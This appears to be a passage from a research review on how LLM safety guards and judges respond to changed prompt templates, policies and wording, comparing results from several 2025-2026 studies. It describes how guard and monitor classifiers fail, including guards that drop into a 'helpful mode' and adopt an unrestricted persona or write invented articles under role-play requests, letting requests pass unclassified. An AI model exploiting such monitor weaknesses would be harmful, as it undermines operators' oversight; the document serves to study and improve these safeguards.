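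The parser may be part of the problem. NVIDIA specifies JSON answers for this guard, but the formats that Young lists for the parser include yes/no answers, scores in tags, labels and keywords, not JSON. If that list is complete, the parser may have rejected some valid verdicts.

The parser could also affect Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Young's description mentions only "safe" and "unsafe". In the Qwen team's own tests of the eight-billion-parameter version, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flagged items that are unsafe) on prompts from the Aegis dataset is 91.4 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On ToxicChat, counting it as safe gives the higher score, 82.8 compared with 68.9. The treatment of this one label can therefore change the guard's F1 score by about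 15 points, whereas its accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across the templates in Young's test.

In some of the unreadable outputs, the guard replied to the request instead of judging it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of cases in the main experiment, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young calls this "helpful mode". The guards played along with a role-play, wrote an invented news article and adopted an unrestricted persona. Not all of these replies were harmful. In one, Granite Guardian described how a company might verify financial transactions. The percentages are approximate because Young identified the cases with an automatic search for long conversational answers and checked only a sample by hand.

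Young suggests that these guards fall back on the behaviour of the chat models they were built from, which fits the previous section's account of fine-tuning. But the guards did this under prompts meant for them, so these figures do not come from the template test. The failures could still come from a mismatch if Young's model-specific prompts left out part of the native framing. Otherwise, the requests themselves were enough to make the guards stop classifying. The paper does not include the prompts, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

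Young warns that a guard in this state becomes a source of harmful text, which is true if an application shows the guard's output to someone. Most applications only need the verdict and can discard the rest, so the more likely problem is that the filter has no verdict to act on. If the operator treats parse failures as safe, the request passes.

### Tests in which little changed

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found no loss when they reworded the prompt. Their monitors are language models fine-tuned to flag harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI agents. They trained Qwen3 models with one classification prompt and the answers "1" and "0". Performance did not change when they evaluated the same weights with a paraphrased prompt, or when they replaced the answers with "yes" and "no". The model's answers to individual items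 were also more consistent between the two formats after fine-tuning than before.

This is good evidence that a classifier trained on a single prompt does not have to depend on that prompt's wording. Martin and Roger test a narrower change than Young does, because a paraphrase only rewords the criteria. Their method also hides two of the four kinds of damage described in the previous section. They mainly measure ROC-AUC, which stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, so a monitor with a fixed threshold could still flag more or fewer items after the paraphrase. They also calculate the score only from the probabilities of the two permitted answers, so a parse failure cannot occur. The item-by-item consistency makes a large shift between answer formats less likely, but it does not show how often a parser would have failed.

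Alderete and colleagues made smaller changes, to the content instead of the framing. They trained two models with 400 million parameters each to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which processes text in both directions, and the other was a decoder, which processes it from left to right. They compared two ways of training each model: full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They tested the classifiers on eight versions of every prompt, combining three changes: a line break before and after the text, single spaces in place of longer runs, and quotation marks around the prompt.

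Full fine-tuning beat LoRA in all eight versions. Its lead stayed between 2.03 and 2.21 points on the encoder but varied more, from 1.33 to 2.82 points, on the decoder with an output head.

The lead would stay the same if both classifiers lost ten points, so a stable lead does not prove that the classifiers were stable. The lead's range on the decoder implies that the accuracy of at least one of its two classifiers changed by about 0.75 points or more across the eight versions, but the study does not report their separate accuracies for each version.

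It does report them for a ninth condition, in which the whole prompt was in capital letters. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts flagged and the share of safe prompts passed, so guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | LoRA, as written → capitals | Full fine-tuning, as written → capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with an output head | 78.0 → 60.5 | 80.8 → 57.6 |
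| Decoder that generates a verdict | 78.7 → 62.3 | 81.3 → 62.2 |
| Decoder that generates a verdict and a reason | 82.7 → 74.4 | 82.6 → 74.1 |
| Encoder with an output head | 82.6 → 69.0 | 84.6 → 75.3 |

Every classifier lost between 8 and 23 points when the prompts were in capital letters. The order also changed on the decoder with a head, where full fine-tuning went from almost three points ahead of LoRA to almost three points behind. Capitals rarely change whether a request is harmful, and all ten prompts that the team checked by hand kept their label. But capitals replace nearly every word with tokens that were rare in the training data, whereas a line break or a quotation mark adds a token or two and leaves most of the others intact.

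The decoders trained to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict lost the least. Because of that order, the reason cannot influence the verdict at test time. But each reason named what the prompt requested, so training on the reasons may have tied the verdict more closely to the request and less to particular tokens. The experiment with capitals was not designed to test this explanation.

These figures don't apply directly to a change of template, because capitals altered the content being classified, while a new template alters only the text around it. The figures do show that a classifier can be unaffected by one harmless change and badly affected by another, so a test with extra spaces is weak evidence of how it will handle a rewritten task line.

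### Why some guards moved and others did not

Young attributes the stability of Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian to a general understanding of harm, and suggests that a guard's stability across prompts could indicate how well it generalises. The evidence for this is thin. The two most accurate of the five guards had the smallest ranges, but among the other three, the more accurate guards had larger ranges. ShieldGemma, the most accurate of those three under its native template, had the largest range. The rank correlation between accuracy and stability is 0.6, which is not statistically significant with five guards.

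Results on new prompts contradict the idea more directly. Young wrote 145 prompts that were not in any public dataset, most of them harmful requests disguised as professional ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on these, the largest drop of any guard. Llama Guard 3 1B varied more across templates than Qwen3Guard, but its accuracy dropped by only 9.9 points. A guard's stability across templates therefore seems to be separate from its accuracy on new content.

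At most a small part of the gap arises because strong guards' scores lie further from the threshold, so that the same shift reverses fewer verdicts. In the signal detection model, the shifts that would produce ShieldGemma's range of 20.7 points would still move Qwen3Guard's accuracy by about 15 points, but its actual range was 1.0 point. Either the templates hardly affected Qwen3Guard's scores, or they never replaced its native instructions.

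Size does not sort the guards either. The one-billion-parameter Llama Guard moved less than the eight-billion-parameter Nemotron, and ShieldGemma, with two billion, moved most.

The kind of change matters more clearly. Martin and Roger changed the wording and the answer words but kept the criteria, and they scored the two permitted answers directly. Young's templates differed in wording, policy and answer format at once, and the score also depended on a parser. Correcting a typo in the task line is close to Martin and Roger's experiment. Moving a guard into a generic moderation prompt or another vendor's prompt is the situation Young tested, where some guards lost nothing and one lost 14.6 points.

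It is also unclear whether a range near zero is desirable when the policy changes. If all seven templates did replace Qwen3Guard's own, they would have given it different lists of what counts as unsafe, or perhaps no list in the generic case. Individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions, with the changes cancelling out. Otherwise, the guard was applying the policy it had learned in training and ignoring the one in its prompt, which would be a fault for an operator who edits the policy text and expects the verdicts to follow.

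## Can a guard model be trained to follow whatever policy text it is given?

Keeping the prompt fixed prevents a mismatch, but the prompt contains the policy, so every new rule requires more training. The alternative is to train a guard model on many policies until it can apply whichever one the prompt contains.

Most guard models have not been trained to follow whatever policy they are given. *GSPR* (2025), a paper on guards that reason about policies, reports that developers prefer to keep one fixed list of categories in the prompt because this stabilises performance. It warns that such guards may fail on unfamiliar rules, such as a school's academic integrity policy.

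### New categories for Llama Guard

The first Llama Guard responded to its category list, at least for categories from its training. Inan and colleagues tested it with only one category in the prompt and counted every request that violated a different category as safe. For guns and illegal weapons, the model scored 0.798 on area under the precision-recall curve. That category accounts for 166 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in their full dataset, so a guard that separated safe from unsafe prompts perfectly but ignored the list would have scored about 0.025.

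The evidence for new categories is weaker. Inan's team ran the guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy. The area was 0.837 with Llama Guard's original categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 scored by OpenAI's own moderation service. The 0.010 gain from replacing the taxonomy could mean that the new list barely affected the guard, or that the two lists classify most of these prompts alike. The guard also had trouble naming the right category, partly because its training did not separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

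Further training worked better. After fine-tuning on 20% of the training data in the ToxicChat toxicity dataset, Llama Guard performed about as well as plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. But this adapts the guard to only one more policy, and the operator would have to fine-tune it again for the next.

Categories far from ordinary content moderation caused more trouble. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 described giving Llama Guard 2 two categories, politics and competitors of the bank JP Morgan. The guard kept returning "safe" for a test conversation in which a customer asked about savings accounts and then about doing the same with Goldman Sachs.

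Meta acknowledged in its reply that the guard might not generalise well to categories like these, but the scores it gave show that the policy text had some effect. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 0.020 with the original policy to 0.148 with a version that forbade any mention of competitors and listed Goldman Sachs as one. In log-odds, that is more than half of the distance from 0.020 to a threshold of 0.5. Adding a note that the conversation "engages with financial institutions that compete with JP Morgan" raised the probability only to 0.202, although the note nearly stated the answer.

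Meta suggested more fine-tuning, more detailed guidelines and a different threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would have flagged this conversation under the more explicit policy. Before choosing that threshold, the operator would need to know how permitted conversations score under the same policy, which requires a labelled test set for each custom category.

### Guards that take the operator's policy

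OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two guards built to follow whatever policy they are given, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator writes a policy into the prompt, and the guard reasons about how it applies before classifying the content. OpenAI made the guards from its general gpt-oss models. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as reinforcement fine-tuning on an internal policy-labelling task. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces answers and a reward favours the better ones.

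OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test that put several policies in the prompt at once. An answer counted as correct only if the guard classified the text correctly under every policy. The larger guard got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%. Both did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and the gpt-oss models they came from. Accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these figures, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With five policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy.

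The policy is the only part of the framing that the operator can freely change. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, warns that the guards do not work correctly outside harmony, the chat format OpenAI used in training. Policy wording probably matters too, since OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises on how to write policies and how long to make them. OpenAI also released a set of policies formatted as prompts for these guards in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

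According to the trade publication TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better than these guards on some complex risks, and that the guards may be too slow and need too much computation to run on everything.

### One test set, three rubrics

In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20B with ten other judges, three of which they had trained themselves. They kept the test data fixed and changed the rubric, a policy written as a list of criteria. The data consisted of 520 human-labelled prompt-response pairs from finance, 20 for each of 26 risks such as market manipulation and help with money laundering.

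Each judge classified the pairs under three rubrics. The first followed the HarmBench benchmark and tested whether the response carried out a specific harmful behaviour. The second followed Google's ShieldGemma and tested whether the response violated a stated policy. The third, which was domain-specific, tested whether the response helped an attacker, directly or indirectly, towards a malicious goal in a regulated industry. All three used the same outer template, with fields for the task, the user's query, the response, the criteria and the answer format. The judges had to answer with a single tag and no written reasoning.

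The table gives accuracy in percent. One answer out of 520 is worth 0.19 points.

| Judge | HarmBench-style | ShieldGemma-style | Domain-specific | Cross-prompt range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.50 | 67.31 | 81.92 | 14.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.35 | 85.19 | 85.96 | 6.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.08 | 85.19 | 92.88 | 7.89 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.00 | 59.62 | 84.23 | 24.61 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 65.19 | 87.31 | 63.65 | 23.66 |
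| gpt-oss-20B | 90.96 | 92.23 | 92.31 | 1.35 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 92.69 | 92.23 | 94.62 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 85.00 | 92.50 | 89.81 | 7.50 |
| Lim's judge, fixed rubrics | 93.16 | 91.72 | 92.37 | 1.44 |
| Lim's judge, naive mix | 92.84 | 89.84 | 89.24 | 3.60 |
| Lim's judge, curriculum | 94.23 | 94.12 | 94.88 | 0.76 |

Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner, a guard trained to reason before it answers, varied by about 24 points, more than any of the general models. The shared outer template may have caused some of this variation, because it was not native to either guard and kept GuardReasoner from writing out its reasoning. The results therefore show how these guards perform with new rubrics inside another developer's template. They may perform better with a new category list inside their own templates.

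gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had a larger range than the plain gpt-oss-20B, even though only the safeguard model had been trained to follow policies. It was still the better guard in this comparison, since it was at least as accurate under every rubric. Its range was larger because it improved most under the domain-specific rubric.

### What changed in Llama Guard's verdicts

Lim's team do not report Llama Guard's false-positive rates, but these rates can be calculated from its accuracy and recall. The reported recalls for the three rubrics are 72.73%, 84.42% and 95.13%. These match 224, 260 and 293 out of 308 unsafe items, but no whole number out of the stated 312 gives 84.42%. The F1 scores also fit 308, so the test set probably had 308 unsafe and 212 safe pairs. Using the stated numbers instead would change the false-positive rates below by at most about one point.

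Under the HarmBench-style rubric, 75% accuracy means 390 correct verdicts. The guard caught 224 unsafe items, so the other 166 correct verdicts were on safe items. There were 212 safe items, which leaves 46 false positives. The same calculation works for the other two rubrics, and for GuardReasoner wherever its F1 score is known. The last two columns use the signal detection model from earlier, where d′ measures how well the guard separates safe from unsafe items and a lower c means a stricter guard.

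| Guard and rubric | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, HarmBench-style | 72.7% | 21.7% | 1.39 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma-style | 84.4% | 76.4% | 0.29 | −0.87 |
| Llama Guard 3, domain-specific | 95.1% | 31.6% | 2.14 | −0.59 |
| GuardReasoner, HarmBench-style | 46.8% | 8.0% | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| GuardReasoner, ShieldGemma-style | 81.8% | 4.7% | 2.58 | 0.38 |

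Much of the change in Llama Guard comes from a shift in its operating point. When the rubric changed from HarmBench-style to ShieldGemma-style, the model missed 36 fewer unsafe responses but flagged 116 more safe ones. It then flagged 81% of all responses, and its accuracy of 59.6% was about the same as flagging every response would give.

A new threshold would not have fixed this, though. If the scores had only shifted, recall would have been about 98% at a false-positive rate of 76%, but it was 84%. Llama Guard also became much worse at separating safe from unsafe responses under the ShieldGemma-style rubric, and better under the domain-specific one. The ShieldGemma-style rubric raised GuardReasoner's recall by 35 points while lowering its false-positive rate, which a shift of all scores cannot do.

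### Training on generated rubrics

Lim and colleagues blame such swings on training with a single fixed rubric. In their view, judges trained this way memorise surface signals such as polite refusals instead of checking the criteria. This is costly if a response is safe only when it meets every criterion, since overlooking one lets an unsafe response through. They built their own judge from Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

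1. They took prompts and responses with human safety labels from public datasets, mainly BeaverTails.
2. They gave GPT-4.1 each pair together with its label and asked for a rubric that justified the label for that particular response. The rubric had two to four criteria for "unsafe" and two or three for "safe".
3. A separate judge applied the new rubric to the same pair. If its verdict did not match the human label, they threw the rubric away. About 27,000 examples remained after filtering.
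4. They combined these with about 28,000 examples that used fixed rubrics written by people. Training ran for ten epochs (passes through the data). The first two used only fixed rubrics, and from the third epoch on, the share of generated rubrics rose by ten percentage points each time, reaching 80% in the last.

They call this order a curriculum because the judge learns first from reliable rubrics and then from more varied but noisier ones. The outer format stayed the same throughout training and at test time, so the policy text was the only part of the framing that changed.

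To test whether the order mattered, they trained one version on fixed rubrics only and another on both kinds mixed from the start. The mixed version did worse than the fixed-rubric version under all three test rubrics, and its range was 3.60 points, compared with 1.44. The curriculum did best under all three, with a range of 0.76 points. Its recall never fell below 92.8%, and its false-positive rate works out at about 4% to 6%.

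The curriculum may have done better partly because it contained fewer noisy rubrics, not only because of the order of its training examples. If the epochs were equally long, generated rubrics made up 36% of the curriculum's examples but about 49% of the naive mix. A constant mix with 36% generated rubrics would have separated the two explanations.

Most of the improvement in stability came from training on fixed rubrics, which reduced Gemma 3 12B's range from 6.16 points to 1.44. The curriculum with generated rubrics reduced it by another 0.68 points, or three or four answers out of 520. This is weak evidence that the curriculum helps, because the difference is small and comes from one training run per version and one test set from a single industry. The fixed-rubric result also counts against the claim that fixed rubrics make a judge brittle, since the judge trained on them became both more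 accurate and more stable.

The three rubrics also differ in substance as well as wording. A response that explains how a fraud scheme works might help an attacker indirectly without carrying out a specific harmful behaviour. Its correct label could depend on the rubric, but the test assigned each response only one label.

In a smaller experiment, Lim's team changed only the wording of the domain-specific rubric. They tried replacing words with synonyms, turning questions about what a response did into questions about what it could cause, and combining the two changes. The curriculum judge's accuracy stayed between 94.81% and 95.00%. They did not run this test on the version of the judge trained with fixed rubrics, so the stability may not come from the curriculum.

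### Why ignoring the policy can look like robustness

A guard can have a cross-prompt range of zero either because it applies every rubric correctly or because it ignores them all. Suppose a test set has 100 items, and policies A and B disagree about ten of them. One guard learned policy A in training and applies it whatever the prompt contains. The other applies the policy in the prompt without error. The table shows both guards' accuracy under each policy, for each way the experimenter might choose the correct labels.

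| Guard | Policy A's labels used for both prompts | Labels matched to the policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies policy A | 100% and 100%, range 0 | 100% and 90%, range 10 |
| Applies the policy in the prompt | 100% and 90%, range 10 | 100% and 100%, range 0 |

If the labels stay fixed when the policy changes, a guard that ignores its prompt looks perfectly robust, while one that follows its policy looks unstable. If the two policies agreed on every item, both guards would have a range of zero. So the range can identify a guard that follows its policy only if the policies disagree about some items and the experimenter relabels those items.

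Lim and colleagues used fixed labels, so their 0.76 points could come from a judge that follows rubrics or from one that has learned a good general idea of unsafe financial advice. Their training data also used fixed labels. Every generated rubric had to reproduce the response's existing label, so the judge was never trained on an example whose correct verdict changed with the rubric. Llama Guard's training did include such examples, because Inan's team removed the violated categories from some prompts.

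Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) test a judge in two ways in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They reword a policy without changing its meaning, which should leave the verdicts unchanged, and they change its strictness, which should alter them. A judge that ignores the policy trivially passes the first test but fails the second.

### Do judges change their verdicts when the policy changes?

Alloula and colleagues measured the second kind of response in 13 judges. Ten were general models, and three were made for safety classification: gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. The main dataset had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Annotators had recorded each prompt's category and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy based on those two features.

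Under the standard policy, content was unsafe if it was severe in one of five categories. One variant made all content about self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, including a request for self-harm resources. To follow the variants, the judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. That is at most a third of the required changes, and less if some of the verdicts they changed were on the wrong items.

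Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard definition. Together with the results for the variants, this suggests that the judges mostly applied the definition of safety they already had. The first result alone would not prove that they ignored the policy, because the standard policy resembles the ones that AI companies train into their models. Three rewordings of the prompt also had little effect on most judges' accuracy, so the judges were robust by that measure even though they largely failed to follow the policy.

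The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with this definition. Most were more than 95% accurate under a policy that classified only ball sports as unsafe, while Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse. The harmful prompts are safe under the sports policy, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya still got 15% to 45% of them wrong. Judges also used new facts. On 194 English prompts containing recent slang or events, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06.

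Alloula's team then removed the idea of safety from the task by asking the judges for category 1 or 2 instead of "unsafe" or "safe". With this prompt, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the variant policies. Clearer instructions may account for part of the gain, because the new prompt also spelled out which content belonged in each category, whereas the safety version worked through severity levels. Balanced accuracy on the variant policies rose in eight of the ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

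These averages may not describe gpt-oss-safeguard, the only guard in the study trained to accept any policy. The paper does not name it among the judges that struggled with the sports policy, but does not separately discuss how well it followed the other policies. The results for Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron may also be affected by a prompt mismatch, because the researchers kept much of each guard's recommended layout but asked for different answer words.

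Weng and colleagues found a far stronger response in four small general models that judged records of AI agents' actions. Switching from a strict to a lenient version of the same policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and only one of almost 400 changes went from safe to unsafe. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59% of its verdicts.

A judge can pass Weng's test by becoming less likely to flag any item when the policy sounds lenient, because the test checks the direction of the changes but not whether the right items changed. Alloula's first variant relaxes one category and tightens another, so a uniform shift in the judge's scores can't satisfy it. Judges may therefore follow a general instruction to be more lenient and still fail to apply a detailed rule that contradicts their training. An operator who changes the policy for one category needs a judge that can apply such a rule.

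### Training on both kinds of change

A training method can reward a guard for ignoring its policy just as a test can. One approach to prompt robustness adds a penalty to the loss whenever two prompts lead to different outputs for the same content:

L = L_labels + λ · D(p(· | T₁(x)), p(· | T₂(x)))

Here L_labels is the usual loss on the correct answers, D measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Sadrieh tested a version of this on general language tasks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence as D. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, so a guard that ignored the framing completely would incur no penalty. That is harmless if T₁ and T₂ state the same policy in different words, but if they state different policies, the penalty trains the guard to ignore the difference.

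A contrastive penalty instead pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts that mean the same thing. Sadrieh found that it mainly aligned examples with the same label, not different phrasings of the same prompt. The two methods that reduced the variation per example did not use this penalty. One computes a separate update for each phrasing, drops the smallest changes, finds the direction in which most of the updates move each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. The other drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both would need the same care in a guard, because they train the model to respond alike to whatever prompts the developer groups together.

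To learn to follow policies, a guard needs training examples where the same content gets different labels under different policies. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such examples in *AdaGuard* for a guard that reviews AI agents' actions. Their 10,939 training examples include cases where the policy changes and cases where the behaviour changes, with policies of one to 100 rules. The guard must give its verdict, list every rule the agent violated and explain its answer. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, reusing an existing labelled set for reinforcement learning under specific policies and encouraging the model to justify each verdict from the policy text.

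The four-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard was 89.3% accurate on its own test set but only 71.8% accurate on DynaBench. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced that test along with another family of guards for user-written policies. The two tests differ in content and difficulty, so the 17.5-point gap does not measure how much accuracy AdaGuard loses on unfamiliar policies. But using the guard with a new policy is more like the DynaBench test than AdaGuard's own, so an operator cannot take 89.3% as an estimate of how it will perform.

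## How much does wording matter for a judge that was never trained on one prompt?

Some teams prompt a general language model to judge safety instead of using a guard model. Such a judge has no native template, because nobody fine-tuned it on a particular safety prompt. Its prompt can still differ between evaluation and deployment. One team might measure its error rates with a prompt from a paper, while another team writes new instructions for the product.

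In Alloula's study, rewording hardly changed the accuracy of most judges, and these judges also largely ignored the policy they were given. Rewording had much larger effects in other experiments.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one answer from each of six target models to each of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six targets, then judged every answer under each of 12 prompts. Zhang reports 28,812 judgments, 12 more than this design implies. The software could not parse 4.6% of them, which left 27,485.

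The 12 prompts followed a two-by-two design with three wordings in each cell. With atomic prompts, the judge had to split the answer into claims and call it harmful if any claim gave actionable, dangerous information. With holistic prompts, it had to give one overall verdict. Half of each type gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety expert, and the other half only stated the task. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request.

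The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful. The averages over all six targets are calculated from Zhang's results.

| Prompt type | DeepSeek V3, wordings 1 / 2 / 3 | Average of six targets, wordings 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, persona | 15.3 / 13.3 / 33.3 | 6.6 / 5.7 / 15.8 |
| Atomic, neutral | 21.1 / 17.8 / 35.1 | 10.2 / 8.9 / 17.2 |
| Holistic, persona | 29.0 / 23.0 / 37.4 | 12.9 / 10.0 / 17.5 |
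| Holistic, neutral | 31.8 / 20.3 / 37.5 | 14.5 / 9.2 / 17.6 |

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate on the same answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a range of 24.2 points (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 28.7). The range was 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1. The judge found few harmful answers from MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 under any prompt, so their rates could not vary as much.

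The two features that Zhang varied on purpose mattered less than the wording. Holistic prompts raised the average harmful rate by about three points over atomic ones, and neutral prompts raised it by about 1.5 points over those with a persona. Rewording a prompt while keeping both features the same changed DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. In the combination with that largest change, the second wording describes the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" and the third as "a seasoned content safety specialist". Both require a claim-by-claim analysis.

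The third wording gave the highest average in all four cells. Zhang suggests that the description of the persona made the judge stricter, but the neutral prompts, which have no persona, follow the same pattern. No obvious phrase sets the third system prompts apart from the others. Each prompt also included a user message that presented the request and the answer, and Zhang describes the structure of these messages but doesn't print their wording. If the third version of that message was also different, the wording changed more than the system prompts alone show.

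### Most of the movement came from copyright

The harmful rate on copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. The next largest range was 5.4 points, for misinformation, followed by chemical and biological threats (4.3), cybercrime (3.5), illegal activities (3.1), general harm (1.6) and harassment (0).

Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a 39.6-point change there can shift the overall rate by 9.9 points. The other categories together can shift it by at most 2.7 points. The average across the six targets varied by 11.9 points, so copyright probably accounts for about four fifths of the effect. That share is approximate because Zhang's category averages imply an overall harmful rate of about 9%, while the rates in the table average 12%.

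Zhang's explanation is that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer that paraphrases a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm may have made this worse, since it is hard to say whether a passage from a novel is "actionable information". An operator who wants to filter requests about weapons or hacking should therefore expect a smaller range than the headline 24 points. But a smaller range can still be large in proportion to the average. For chemical and biological threats, the judge found only 5.5% of answers harmful on average, with a range of 4.3 points. The result for harassment can't be used to assess robustness, because the judge found no harmful answers in that category under any prompt.

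### Which model looks safer?

Benchmarks often use harmful rates to rank models. Zhang compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average τ was 0.89, so the rankings from two prompts differed on less than one of the 15 pairs of models on average.

The prompts disagreed mostly about the order of models with similar rates. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and in 83.6% of the resamples at least two prompts put GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. This figure overstates the instability, because a resample counts even if only one of the 12 prompts reverses the order by a small margin. On the full set, GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine prompts, the two tied under one, and Claude's rate was higher under two, by 1.8 and 0.2 points.

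DeepSeek had the highest rate under every prompt. Zhang also calls MiniMax's rank as the safest model stable, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 was inconsistent in 51.5% of the resamples. A benchmark with a single judge prompt can therefore identify a model that is much worse than the rest, but it can't establish which of two models is safer when they differ by one or two points.

In a second experiment, Zhang gave three judges different prompts, which distorted the comparison between them. GLM-5 got all the third wordings, Claude the other atomic prompts and MiniMax the other holistic prompts. Claude flagged the fewest answers (7.9%, against 8.6% for MiniMax and 14.2% for GLM-5), even though it was stricter than either judge when given the same prompts. In the first experiment, Claude had flagged about 17.0% of answers with GLM-5's prompts and 11.6% with MiniMax's.

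### Disagreement is not error

Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so Zhang's study shows how much the results vary between prompts but not which prompt is most accurate. DeepSeek's true harmful rate under the shared definition could be 13%, 37% or something else. The strictest prompt might be the most accurate, and replacing it with a milder one would then introduce errors. Zhang concludes only that such benchmarks are under-specified.

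The parsing failures probably don't explain the result, since their share was similar for all prompts, between 3.6% and 5.4%. Zhang's own check on this point is weaker evidence than it looks, because it lists a range of 6.4 points for GLM-5 where the main result is 18.6, and its figures seem to come from the experiment with three judges.

All these figures are from the manuscript before peer review. Zhang notes that a revised version, accepted for a conference in July 2026, may differ, so anyone who needs the exact numbers will want to check that version.

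*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests prompted judges on labelled items from seven public datasets, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The judge answers (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

Hu then reworded the policy for four models on three of the datasets. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model still leaned towards the same kind of error. This test is lenient, because a model that flags far too much can flag much less and still lean the same way. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) reports that the same rewording changed false-positive rates by up to 48 points.

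With the policy and content unchanged, swapping the letters so that (B) meant "flag" reversed the model's lean in four of the 12 cases. All four involved Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. Hu attributes the reversals to a bias towards one answer position, and keeps the wording and the order of the letters fixed when comparing models.

### How far the score of one input moves

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of model outputs from 0 to 1, then used the scores to select training data for another model. When they paraphrased the judge's prompt, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for final responses, 0.67 for complete outputs and 0.58 for the reasoning alone. They call this consistent, but a correlation of 0.67 means that the scores under one prompt account for less than half of the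 variance under the other. Their method selects pairs of complete outputs whose scores differ by more than 0.5, so a paraphrase could easily change which pairs are selected.

Weng, Li and Martin measured how much the scores for individual inputs changed with the prompt's wording. They tested seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on two labelled benchmarks. UnsafeBench contains images, and HoliSafe-Bench contains images paired with a question. None of the models had extra training for the task. Each of the 15 prompts asked for U (unsafe) or S (safe) as the first token. Five prompts allowed nothing else, five allowed a short explanation afterwards, and five allowed an explanation in a set format. The score was the probability of U, rescaled so that the probabilities of U and S added up to 1.

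The standard deviation of one input's score across the 15 prompts averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. For comparison, if an input scored 1 with one prompt and 0 with the other 14, the standard deviation would be 0.25.

Letting the judge explain its answer made no visible difference. The three groups of prompts account for 13% of the variance, and a random split of the 15 prompts into three groups would account for 14% on average. As in Zhang's experiment, the variation came from rewording prompts that asked for the same thing.

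Some prompts also worsened the ranking of unsafe images against safe ones. For Gemma 3 on UnsafeBench, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.81 under the best prompt to 0.35 under the worst. A value below 0.5 means that safe images tended to score higher than unsafe ones. The worst prompt began "Binary safety decision required" and looks no more likely to cause problems than the others.

Rescaling also hid some failures to answer. On HoliSafe-Bench, Llama 3.2 put an average of 41% of its probability on tokens other than the verdicts U and S.

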